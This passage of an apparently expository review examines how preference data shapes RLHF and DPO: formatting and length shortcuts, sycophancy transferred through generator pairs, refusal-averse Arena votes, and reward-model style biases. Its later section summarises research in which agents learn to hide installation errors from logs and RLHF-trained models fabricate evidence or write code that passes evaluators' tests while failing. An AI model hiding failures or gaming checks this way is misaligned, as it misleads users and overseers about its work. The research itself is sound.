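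p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r)

The first term covers pairs in which only the chosen response has bullet points, and the bracket covers the ties. If the rejected responses have more bullet points, the guesser can simply do the opposite, so in general

accuracy = ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|

For example, if 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones have bullet points, only the chosen response has them in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. Another 38% are ties, and the coin toss gets half of those right. The guesser is therefore right 56 + 19 = 75% of the time without reading either response. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this figure. It also doesn't matter whether the two models tend to use bullet points on the same prompts, because any extra ties replace equal numbers of right and wrong guesses.

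An average over the whole dataset can hide the shortcut. Suppose half the prompts are maths problems and half are casual chat. In maths, 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses have bullet points, a gap of +0.6. In chat the figures are reversed, a gap of −0.6. The gaps cancel, so bullet points predict the label no better than chance overall, but within each domain their presence or absence predicts it 80% of the time. A language model can easily tell maths problems from chat, so it can learn to use bullet points in maths and avoid them in chat. An audit therefore has to check each kind of prompt separately.

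Drawing responses from a larger pool of models weakens the shortcut, because the model that uses more bullet points isn't always on the chosen side. The accuracy then depends on the average gap across pairs:

accuracy = ½ + ½|average of (p_c − p_r)|

If the gap is +0.5 in half the pairs and −0.3 in the other half, the average is 0.1 and the accuracy falls to 55%. The accuracy falls to 50% if the labels depend only on real quality and bullet points are unrelated to quality across the pool. But if better models also tend to write longer answers, length will still predict the label no matter how many models contribute. An LLM judge can also add its own biases.

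### What single-pair data does in training

To test the theory, Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset designed for OLMo2-1B, a small open model. An LLM judge had ranked its responses, which came from many models. They kept the prompts but made five new datasets, each with responses from a single pair of models, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 percentage points. The single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average, and the best of the five raised it by only 0.67. They also trained six other models on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, and all six did better with the original data.

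The single-pair data was nonetheless easier to fit. During training, the share of pairs in which the chosen response had the higher implicit reward was about 27% higher than with the original data, without a matching improvement on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues see this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. This isn't proof, because a judge's labels may be noisier and therefore harder to fit, and regenerating the responses may have changed the real difference in quality.

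The responses contained shortcuts. The larger model wrote the longer response in about 82% of Qwen3 pairs and 87% of Gemma2 pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. In the OLMo2 pairs, length barely predicted the label, but formatting predicted it much better. A simple classifier was given 11 formatting features of answers to maths word problems, such as bold text and boxed results. It ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of generators and 100% of the time for another.

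Curci and colleagues did not remove these features and retrain, so they can't say how much harm the features caused. They tested whether generating responses with more models would help. They sorted nine models into three tiers of ability and always labelled the higher-tier response as chosen, without using a judge. A mid-tier model could therefore write the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in another. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

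| Trained model | Original data with judge | Average of single pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Using more generators improved three of the four models, mainly at following instructions, but closed less than half of the gap with the original data. The rest of the gap could come from the judge or other differences between the datasets. Most of the nine generators also weren't used in the single-pair experiments, so diversity wasn't the only thing that changed.

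No trained model had more than 8 billion parameters, and all experiments used the same prompts. The results also depended on the learning rate. Rates that suited the original data often damaged models trained on single pairs, so the researchers tried lower rates for those. Geng and colleagues had matched a judge-based dataset with a single pair of generators, but they used different prompts and a different starting model, and the experiments don't show which difference explains the disagreement.

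Huang and Goyal isolated the effect of the label by labelling the same response pairs in two ways. Each pair contained one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B. A reward model scored Gemma's response higher about 70% of the time, while the fixed labels always marked it as chosen. On AlpacaEval, a test of general chat ability, training on the reward model's labels raised a small Llama 3.2 model's win rate from 14.2% to 20.0%, and training on the fixed labels lowered it to 10.3%. An older Llama 2 model showed a much smaller difference, 14.1% against 13.3%. Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and the models trained on the fixed labels learned stylistic habits of this kind. Some of the damage may instead come from pairs in which Mistral's answer was better.

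In *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each pair contained one response from the model being trained and one from another model. When either could be the chosen response, the trained model averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. It averaged 23.4 when its own response was always chosen and 15.9 when its own response was always rejected, slightly below its score of 16.9 before training. He, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model learned superficial patterns that distinguish its own writing. Always rejecting its responses also trains the model against what it would normally write.

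### Selecting pairs by how they differ

Trained models tend to copy the most common differences in their data, whether or not those differences are useful. Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the chosen and rejected responses in 200 pairs, then do the same for a Llama 2 model's answers before and after training. The two distributions of differences were similar both for relevant features such as helpfulness (a KL divergence of 0.21) and for irrelevant ones such as tone (0.13).

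They therefore propose selecting pairs that differ a lot in quality but little in anything else. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), is

DCRM = [σ(reward gap) − ½] / (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1)

The edit distance is the number of tokens that must change to turn one response into the other. The log-probability difference measures how much more likely the reference policy is to generate one response than the other. If two pairs have the same reward gap but their distances add up to 99 and 499, the first pair scores five times as high.

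Across the datasets tested, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval. Selecting pairs by DCRM from an existing pool of responses usually improved results, for example from 20.0% to 24.5% for the Llama 3.2 model with Gemma and Mistral responses. Selecting pairs only to minimise the distance between responses did much worse, because it also removed the useful differences. DCRM also depends on the quality of the reward model used to calculate the reward gap.

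It is less clear how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses should be. In experiments by He and colleagues, which scored responses from 0 to 9, gaps of 2 or 3 worked best. The benchmark average was 1.3 points higher with these gaps than with gaps of 1, and 5.4 points higher than with gaps of 4 or more. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.4 points better than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. Geng and colleagues found instead that the size of the gap matters most once the chosen response is not much worse than the model's own. The experiments used different prompts, generators and benchmarks, so a gap recommended for one dataset may not suit another.

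Many labels in existing datasets are also questionable. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five widely used open datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model scored the chosen response above the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. The remaining 20–30% aren't all labelling errors, since reward models also make mistakes and some pairs contain nearly identical responses.

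Filtering partly on these scores helped, but the first filtered mixture contained too few information-seeking and reasoning prompts. Models trained on it were worse at coding and following instructions than models trained on TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Djuhera and colleagues then put some examples back. The final mixture, UltraMix, was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and raised a Llama model's benchmark average from 50.1 to 56.0, while TuluDPO raised it to 54.0.

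### Traits that pass through neutral pairs

A model can also pick up a trait that doesn't appear in any of its pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a more recent open model. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers as the user, for example by claiming that a textbook said otherwise. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

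Nothing in the data obviously taught the model to give in to the user. Only 4% of the examples contained more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 of these, and none showed a model abandoning a correct answer. Chosen responses agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false claim by the user, that response was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

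The difference came from the models that wrote the responses. Nearly half the data followed the delta learning recipe, with Qwen3-32B writing every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. On the same test, the larger model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

The Bradley–Terry model suggests why. Suppose a pair contains two texts, y₁ and y₂, one from each generator, and the task is to guess which is the chosen one. If p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected generators give to a text, the odds that y₁ is the chosen one are

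[p_C(y₁) / p_R(y₁)] ÷ [p_C(y₂) / p_R(y₂)]

The gap between two rewards is the logarithm of these odds, so the labels fit exactly if

r(y) = log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

up to a constant. A response therefore gets a high reward for being more typical of the chosen generator than of the rejected one, in every respect at once. By this formula, a reply that is 22.5 times as likely to come from the chosen generator gets a reward of log 22.5 = 3.1. The pairs contained no replies of this kind, so the formula alone doesn't explain the result. The student seems to have learned to resemble one generator more than the other, and this generalised to a situation it hadn't seen in training.

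Blank and colleagues then trained 15 students on responses from different pairs of generators. The logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect a general difference in ability. Supervised training on the chosen responses alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, which suggests that the contrast between the generators matters more than the chosen responses. Six other methods that train on such contrasts raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO.

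Filtering the data did not reduce sycophancy, apparently because many pairs each contributed a little to it. The researchers removed 60,000 pairs whose effect on the model's internal activations resembled the unwanted change in behaviour. In earlier work by others, removing 30,000 pairs this way had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. About 75,000 randomly chosen delta learning pairs, out of some 260,000 examples in the full dataset, were enough to produce the full effect on sycophancy.

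Changing the generators did affect how much sycophancy increased. OLMo 3's developers had also used GPT-4.1 to select responses from a pool of 23 models, and training on those pairs alone produced less than half the increase. Tülu 3's judge-based pairs slightly lowered the sycophancy rate in its 8-billion-parameter model, but when Blank and colleagues regenerated the responses with the two Qwen3 models, training more than doubled the rate. The experiments cover only student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing generators with similar sycophancy rates, but developers can match generators only on traits they think to measure.

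## Which features the labels reward

Developers check their data for traits they already suspect it rewards, such as length or sycophancy. Finding a preference that nobody suspected requires a method that starts from the pairs themselves. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method and applies it to seven widely used datasets.

A preference is measurable in a dataset if it concerns a feature that regularly differs between the two responses in a pair, because labels can't be used to infer preferences about features that both responses share. Annotators express that preference if the feature also predicts which response wins. Developers can look for measurable preferences before they pay for any labels.

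### From pairs of texts to named features

The method first uses an OpenAI model to turn each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives a representation of how the two differ, but a person can't interpret those numbers directly.

Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few active features. Theirs has 32 features and uses an average of four per pair of responses, so each feature tends to represent a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one response having emojis. A feature's value is positive if response A shows more of the trait, negative if B does, and zero if the pair doesn't differ on it. They train a separate autoencoder on each dataset, without using the labels.

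A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the difference between the responses in a few words. The description could be wrong, so another model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The researchers keep a feature only if these marks correlate with the feature's actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

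The labels come in at the last step. For each remaining feature, a logistic regression predicts which response wins:

P(A over B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the regression fits α, β and γ. Because the formula includes length, β measures how strongly the feature predicts winning among responses of equal length. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate. This correlation doesn't prove that annotators chose a response because of the feature, but a reward model can learn it either way.

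To find out how much the features miss, Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model trained on the same labels. They scored both by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average per dataset, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the full embeddings' improvement. The share of the reward model's improvement was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, so some preferences are much harder to reduce to a short list of features. Movva and colleagues had removed maths, coding and other questions with a correct answer, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

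Annotators' explanations give some independent support. The Community Alignment dataset includes written reasons for some choices, which the method never used. In 60.4% of cases, the reason matched at least one of the pair's four most active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

### What the datasets have in common and where they conflict

The way developers generate responses strongly affects what a dataset can measure. PRISM, a collection of conversations on contentious topics, and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM sampled its answers independently from 21 language models, and the answers differ mostly in tone and in whether the model engages with the topic. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately diverse values. Those answers differ in what they recommend, for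 example a luxury trip or a cheap one, while the style stays fairly constant.

Across the datasets, annotators favour direct, relevant answers and prefer headings and lists to plain paragraphs. Most other preferences are specific to one dataset. The table shows some of them, with changes in win rate in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
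| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

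To compare datasets with different features, Movva and colleagues used an LLM judge to mark the same traits in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raise a response's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lower it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly prefer an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM is a dislike of informality. The Reddit labels come from upvotes on comments, so they reflect what entertains readers as well as what helps the person who asked. Developers often mix such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture has no information about which audience's preferences to apply.

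A feature can also predict the label for reasons that don't carry over to new prompts. The sustainability result probably reflects annotators' dislike of answers that change the subject. In one pair, the user wants ideas for an elegant outfit for a formal event. The chosen answer suggests a black tuxedo, while the rejected one begins by explaining that sustainability should come first. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75% of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the centre or on the left. A reward model trained on such pairs could still learn to penalise sustainability even when the user has asked about it.

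### Arena voters and refusals

The strongest preference on Chatbot Arena is against refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was most active and found that typically one response refused a toxic request and the other complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected labels in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the corrected data, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model prefers the right response. A model trained on the original labels got 8.9% right, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. The model trained with 1,000 labels swapped got 46.2%. The paper's headline safety gain of 37% is the difference between these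 two scores in percentage points. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including maths and instruction following, did not change significantly.

That is a large effect for 1,000 labels, especially since Blank and colleagues removed 60,000 pairs without reducing sycophancy. The dislike of refusals is probably easier to correct than sycophancy because it is concentrated in pairs that are easy to recognise. But the corrected reward model still got more than half the safety questions wrong, and Movva and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with it.

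Swapping labels also replaces the voters' judgement with the developers'. In one of the pairs, the user asked for a mock interview with a plane crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. One model wrote it, the other refused, and the voter preferred the story. A designer could reasonably agree that a tasteless story is better than a refusal.

Arena votes also determine chatbot rankings. When the researchers recalculated them with the 1,000 labels swapped, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

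### Turning labels into written principles

Another approach describes the labels in sentences from the start. In constitutional AI, a language model labels responses according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process. It starts with existing labels and looks for at most n principles that would let a language model reproduce as many of those labels as possible.

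Their algorithm shows a language model one labelled pair at a time and asks for rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups near-identical rules and keeps one from each group. The model then checks each remaining rule against the pairs and records which response the rule favours, or whether the rule is irrelevant. The algorithm discards rules that rarely apply or predict the labels badly, and the n rules that predict them best become the constitution.

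A language model might reproduce ordinary labels from its default judgments, without needing the constitution, so Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a set of human choices from AlpacaEval. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels when it had no constitution. With a constitution based on 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on unseen pairs.

They also tested suspicious-looking principles on about 13,000 pairs. Selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the relevant choices on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. Selecting numbered lists matched 62.3% on Arena and 71.6% on PRISM, but applied to fewer pairs. Selecting vague answers matched only 26–27%, so annotators in both datasets usually rejected them.

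Several constitutions may fit the same labels equally well, for instance when longer answers are also more thorough. The algorithm can't determine which of them, if any, the annotators followed.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the top ten features or principles from each on five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be more general and did not include Arena users' dislike of refusals. But 21 principles still added information in a regression that included both lists, so the methods partly complement each other.

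Some of the same researchers later built a tool for measuring individual traits. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) have a language model mark which response in each pair shows more of a trait, then compare these marks with the human choices:

strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the responses differ on the trait, and agreement is how often people choose the response with more of it in those pairs. For example, if one response is clearly wordier in 80% of pairs and people choose it in 60% of those, the strength is (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.8 = 0.16. A trait has the same strength if responses differ on it in only 20% of pairs but people choose the response with more of it in 90% of those.

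On Chatbot Arena, structured formatting has a strength of 0.17, verbosity 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. Two answers probably differ in formatting more often than in correctness, which raises the strength of formatting, and a language model judged which answer was more correct. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that voters care more about formatting than correctness.

The tool can also compare two models. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick competed on Chatbot Arena while the public received a different version. Given the same prompts, the Arena version was wordier (a strength of 0.97, where the maximum is 1) and used more bold and italic text (0.96). Arena voters favour both traits, but the comparison doesn't establish whether Meta had tuned the model to win votes.

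### When length and structure are part of quality

Researchers have known for years that preference labels correlate with length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) investigated this correlation in RLHF, and Movva and colleagues now routinely control for length. Chatbot Arena's operators have added corrections for style and sentiment to their leaderboard.

But a preference for length or structure isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs and a list may be easier to use. One Community Alignment annotator, comparing plans for a bicycle tour, explained that "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". Tastes also differ. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators in that dataset prefer paragraphs to lists, even though lists win by a wide margin overall.

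Regression can only partly explain why raters prefer formatted answers. On Chatbot Arena, formatted answers beat unformatted ones of the same length, so length alone doesn't account for the preference. Formatted answers may also be clearer or more complete, and a regression can't control for completeness unless someone has measured it.

Controlled pairs deal with this by changing one feature and keeping the content as constant as possible. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, for instance by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. It then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any traces of machine rewriting would appear in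 both.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote was taken as the human preference. The researchers then calculated two figures for every preference model, their term for both reward models and LLM judges. Skew is how often the model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. Both are needed because a model could prefer the exaggerated version as often as people do but in different pairs.

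The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. People also liked structure, and the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. On this test, most of the preference for structure reflects something people value. Without the human comparison, the 89.5% rate could be mistaken for a severe bias.

The reward models did worse on length, preferring the padded version 60.1% of the time, with substantial miscalibration. They did worse still on jargon and vagueness, disagreeing with people in more than half the pairs. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features. Exaggerating a feature made people slightly less likely to choose a response (a correlation of −0.12) but made a strong reward model more likely to prefer it (+0.36).

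The training data may explain part of this. All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, which combines several preference datasets. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. The models seem to have amplified a slight preference for jargon in the data into a strong one, although the counts alone don't prove that the data caused it.

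Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by nearly five points for structure, because the extra pairs penalised a feature that the models had valued about as much as people did. Developers who treat every stylistic preference as a bias can therefore make a reward model worse.

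The test covers only single questions in English, and the padding was mostly redundant, so it provides little evidence about length that adds information. It also uses people's votes as the standard of comparison. If a numbered list makes a weak answer look better organised to both people and the reward model, their agreement will count as a success.

### How the annotation set-up changes the labels

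Instructions are the most direct way to influence what annotators reward, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people who share the same values can still disagree about what "helpful" or "harmless" means. It recommends giving annotators concrete rubrics with examples, and having them judge criteria such as accuracy and completeness separately instead of overall quality. It also warns that annotators forced to choose when unsure will produce labels that may not reflect any preference. Greetings and routine facts cause a similar problem, because people rate them only to complete the task.

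The criterion annotators use can strongly affect which answers a reward model prefers. In jailbreak tests by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model trained on helpfulness labels preferred harmful answers far more often than the one trained on harmlessness labels. The two sets of labels also cover different conversations, which may explain some of the difference.

The rating scale matters when developers build pairs from scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, keeping the rest of the human annotation procedure fixed, and found that people and LLM judges agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale. Changing the scale could also affect which pairs exist. Two answers that both get 4 out of 5 from a judge using whole numbers might get 83 and 79 out of 100, which would turn a tie into a chosen and a rejected response.

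Labels from an LLM judge can favour the same traits as human labels, but more strongly. In the MultiPref dataset, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled each of about 10,000 pairs. *Feedback Forensics* measured how strongly each group's choices favoured particular traits.

| The response | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is more verbose | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
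| Has more structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Uses more formal language | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Is more concise | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judge may follow simpler rules than people do, and non-experts simpler rules than experts. Part of the difference could also arise because the judge is more consistent. If someone shared the judge's taste but accidentally picked the wrong response in 10% of pairs, every strength would shrink by a fifth. The figure for verbosity would fall from 0.38 to 0.30, which is close to the experts' figure. But for accidental errors to explain the experts' result, experts would have to be more careless than non-experts. It seems more likely that experts give more weight to qualities such as accuracy.

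Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar problem when they used the controlled pairs to test three later judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, and they favoured sycophantic answers much more than people did. Newer models have since replaced all three and may have different biases.

A judge that scores well on a benchmark doesn't necessarily produce the best training data. A study by He and colleagues had two models score four responses to each prompt, then used the resulting pairs for DPO training. On the original RewardBench, a specialised Skywork reward model had 94.3% accuracy and a general-purpose 70-billion-parameter Llama model had 84.0%. Yet training on the Llama model's labels gave results 1.4 points better on average. The Skywork model appears to be one of the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues later found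 to over-value jargon and vagueness. This may partly explain the result, but neither team tested it.

He and colleagues also found that the judge worked best when it scored each response separately with a simple prompt, without complex guidelines. The advice to give human annotators detailed rubrics may still hold, since people and language models may need different instructions.

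## When annotators approve of what they cannot check

An annotator can see at a glance whether an answer is long or well formatted, but not whether it is correct. Checking a legal citation means looking it up, and checking a program means running it on inputs that might break it. Annotators who skip this work choose the answer that looks better, and the reward model learns what looks good to them. The better-looking answer is usually better, but some answers look better than they are, and a policy can raise its score by producing more of those.

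### Hiding failures and over-displaying success

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an annotator who sees only part of what happened. The annotator might see a log, for example, while the agent works with the whole computer. The annotator forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the log by its average reward under that belief:

judged reward of log o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

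The sum runs over every possible course of events s. G(s) is the true total reward of those events, and B(s | o) is the probability the annotator gives them after reading the log. Standard preference training assumes that annotators see everything, so even with unlimited data it learns the judged reward and treats it as the true one. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The agent can add an instruction to its command that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose a successful installation has a reward of 6, not trying has a reward of 0, a failure with a visible error has a reward of −4, and a failure with a hidden error has a reward of −5, because the user will need longer to find the problem. Half of all attempts succeed. A success looks the same in the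 log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either hid a failure or never tried, and the annotator thinks there is a 20% chance that it hid a failure. The annotator's expected reward for such a log is therefore 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.

| What the agent does | True average reward | Judged average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 | 1 |
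| Installs with errors suppressed | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to suppress errors, although normal logging is better for the user. The annotator hasn't been careless, since a silent log may well be harmless, while an error message shows that something went wrong. The annotator would have to be more than 80% sure that a silent log hides a failure before preferring normal logging.

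Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They measure how much annotators overestimate a policy's reward on average, counting underestimates as zero. A policy shows deceptive inflation if both this overestimate and its judged reward are higher than those of the truly best policy. In the example, the overestimate rises from 0 to 2, because half the attempts fail and annotators overrate each hidden failure by 4. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

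The opposite failure is overjustification, where the policy gives up true reward to stop annotators from underestimating its reward. Suppose another installation always succeeds and is worth 6, but prints nothing by default. The agent can print a long, detailed log, but the user would rather not read it, which lowers the value to 5. If annotators think an empty log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt, they will judge the reward of printing nothing to be 3. The agent therefore learns to print the long log, and the user gets 5 instead of 6.

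Making the annotator more trusting doesn't solve this. At 90% trust, the annotator judges a silent log to be worth a reward of 5.4, so the agent no longer needs the long log, but it also gets 5.4 for doing nothing. If real attempts sometimes fail and print an error, doing nothing scores higher than trying. In a simulation of a similar task with 90% trust, Lang and colleagues' agent learned to skip the installation.

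They also prove that in this model, if the same events always produce the same log and training prefers a suboptimal policy to a truly optimal one, the suboptimal policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The problem would disappear if annotators knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly. An annotator who knew that the agent always tries to install CUDA and always suppresses errors would treat every silent log as a failure. But training changes the policy, so a 20% suspicion might be accurate during labelling, when the agent rarely hides anything, and far too low once the agent has learned from those labels.

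Designers could instead build the annotator's limited view into the learning algorithm. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where the standard method chose a suboptimal policy, and the modified algorithm found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the annotator's choices didn't contain enough information, because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log with or without error suppression. The algorithm therefore can't infer separate rewards for the two from comparisons. The method also requires designers to know what each annotator believes after seeing each log, which is unrealistic outside a toy problem.

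### Evaluators before and after RLHF

Lang and colleagues' examples are deliberately simple. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people on two tasks where the researchers knew the correct answers. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The 35 reading evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten programming evaluators were students with Python experience. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

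The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with three different rewards. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests. This imitates their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

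| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely changed. The last column uses only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the trained models' errors were harder to spot, not just more numerous. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540).

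After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators gave up reading it and relied on their own tests. Its faulty programs often passed all of those tests, while the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of unit tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

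When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The experiment used small models that are now old, and evaluators judged single outputs as right or wrong instead of comparing pairs. The programming reward didn't come from human labels, so the Chatbot Arena result is the most direct evidence about preference data.

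### Do annotators reward agreement?

When annotators can't check a claim, they may rely on whether the answer agrees with them or with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for this in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the response matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3% of unseen pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

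Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response annotators preferred, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed the chance that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful responses. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They got more truthful responses from the same reward model by adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth.

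However, it is often right to agree with users, because they are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far the response agreed with it. They applied this to three datasets and calculated how often the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable.

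| Claims in the conversation | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

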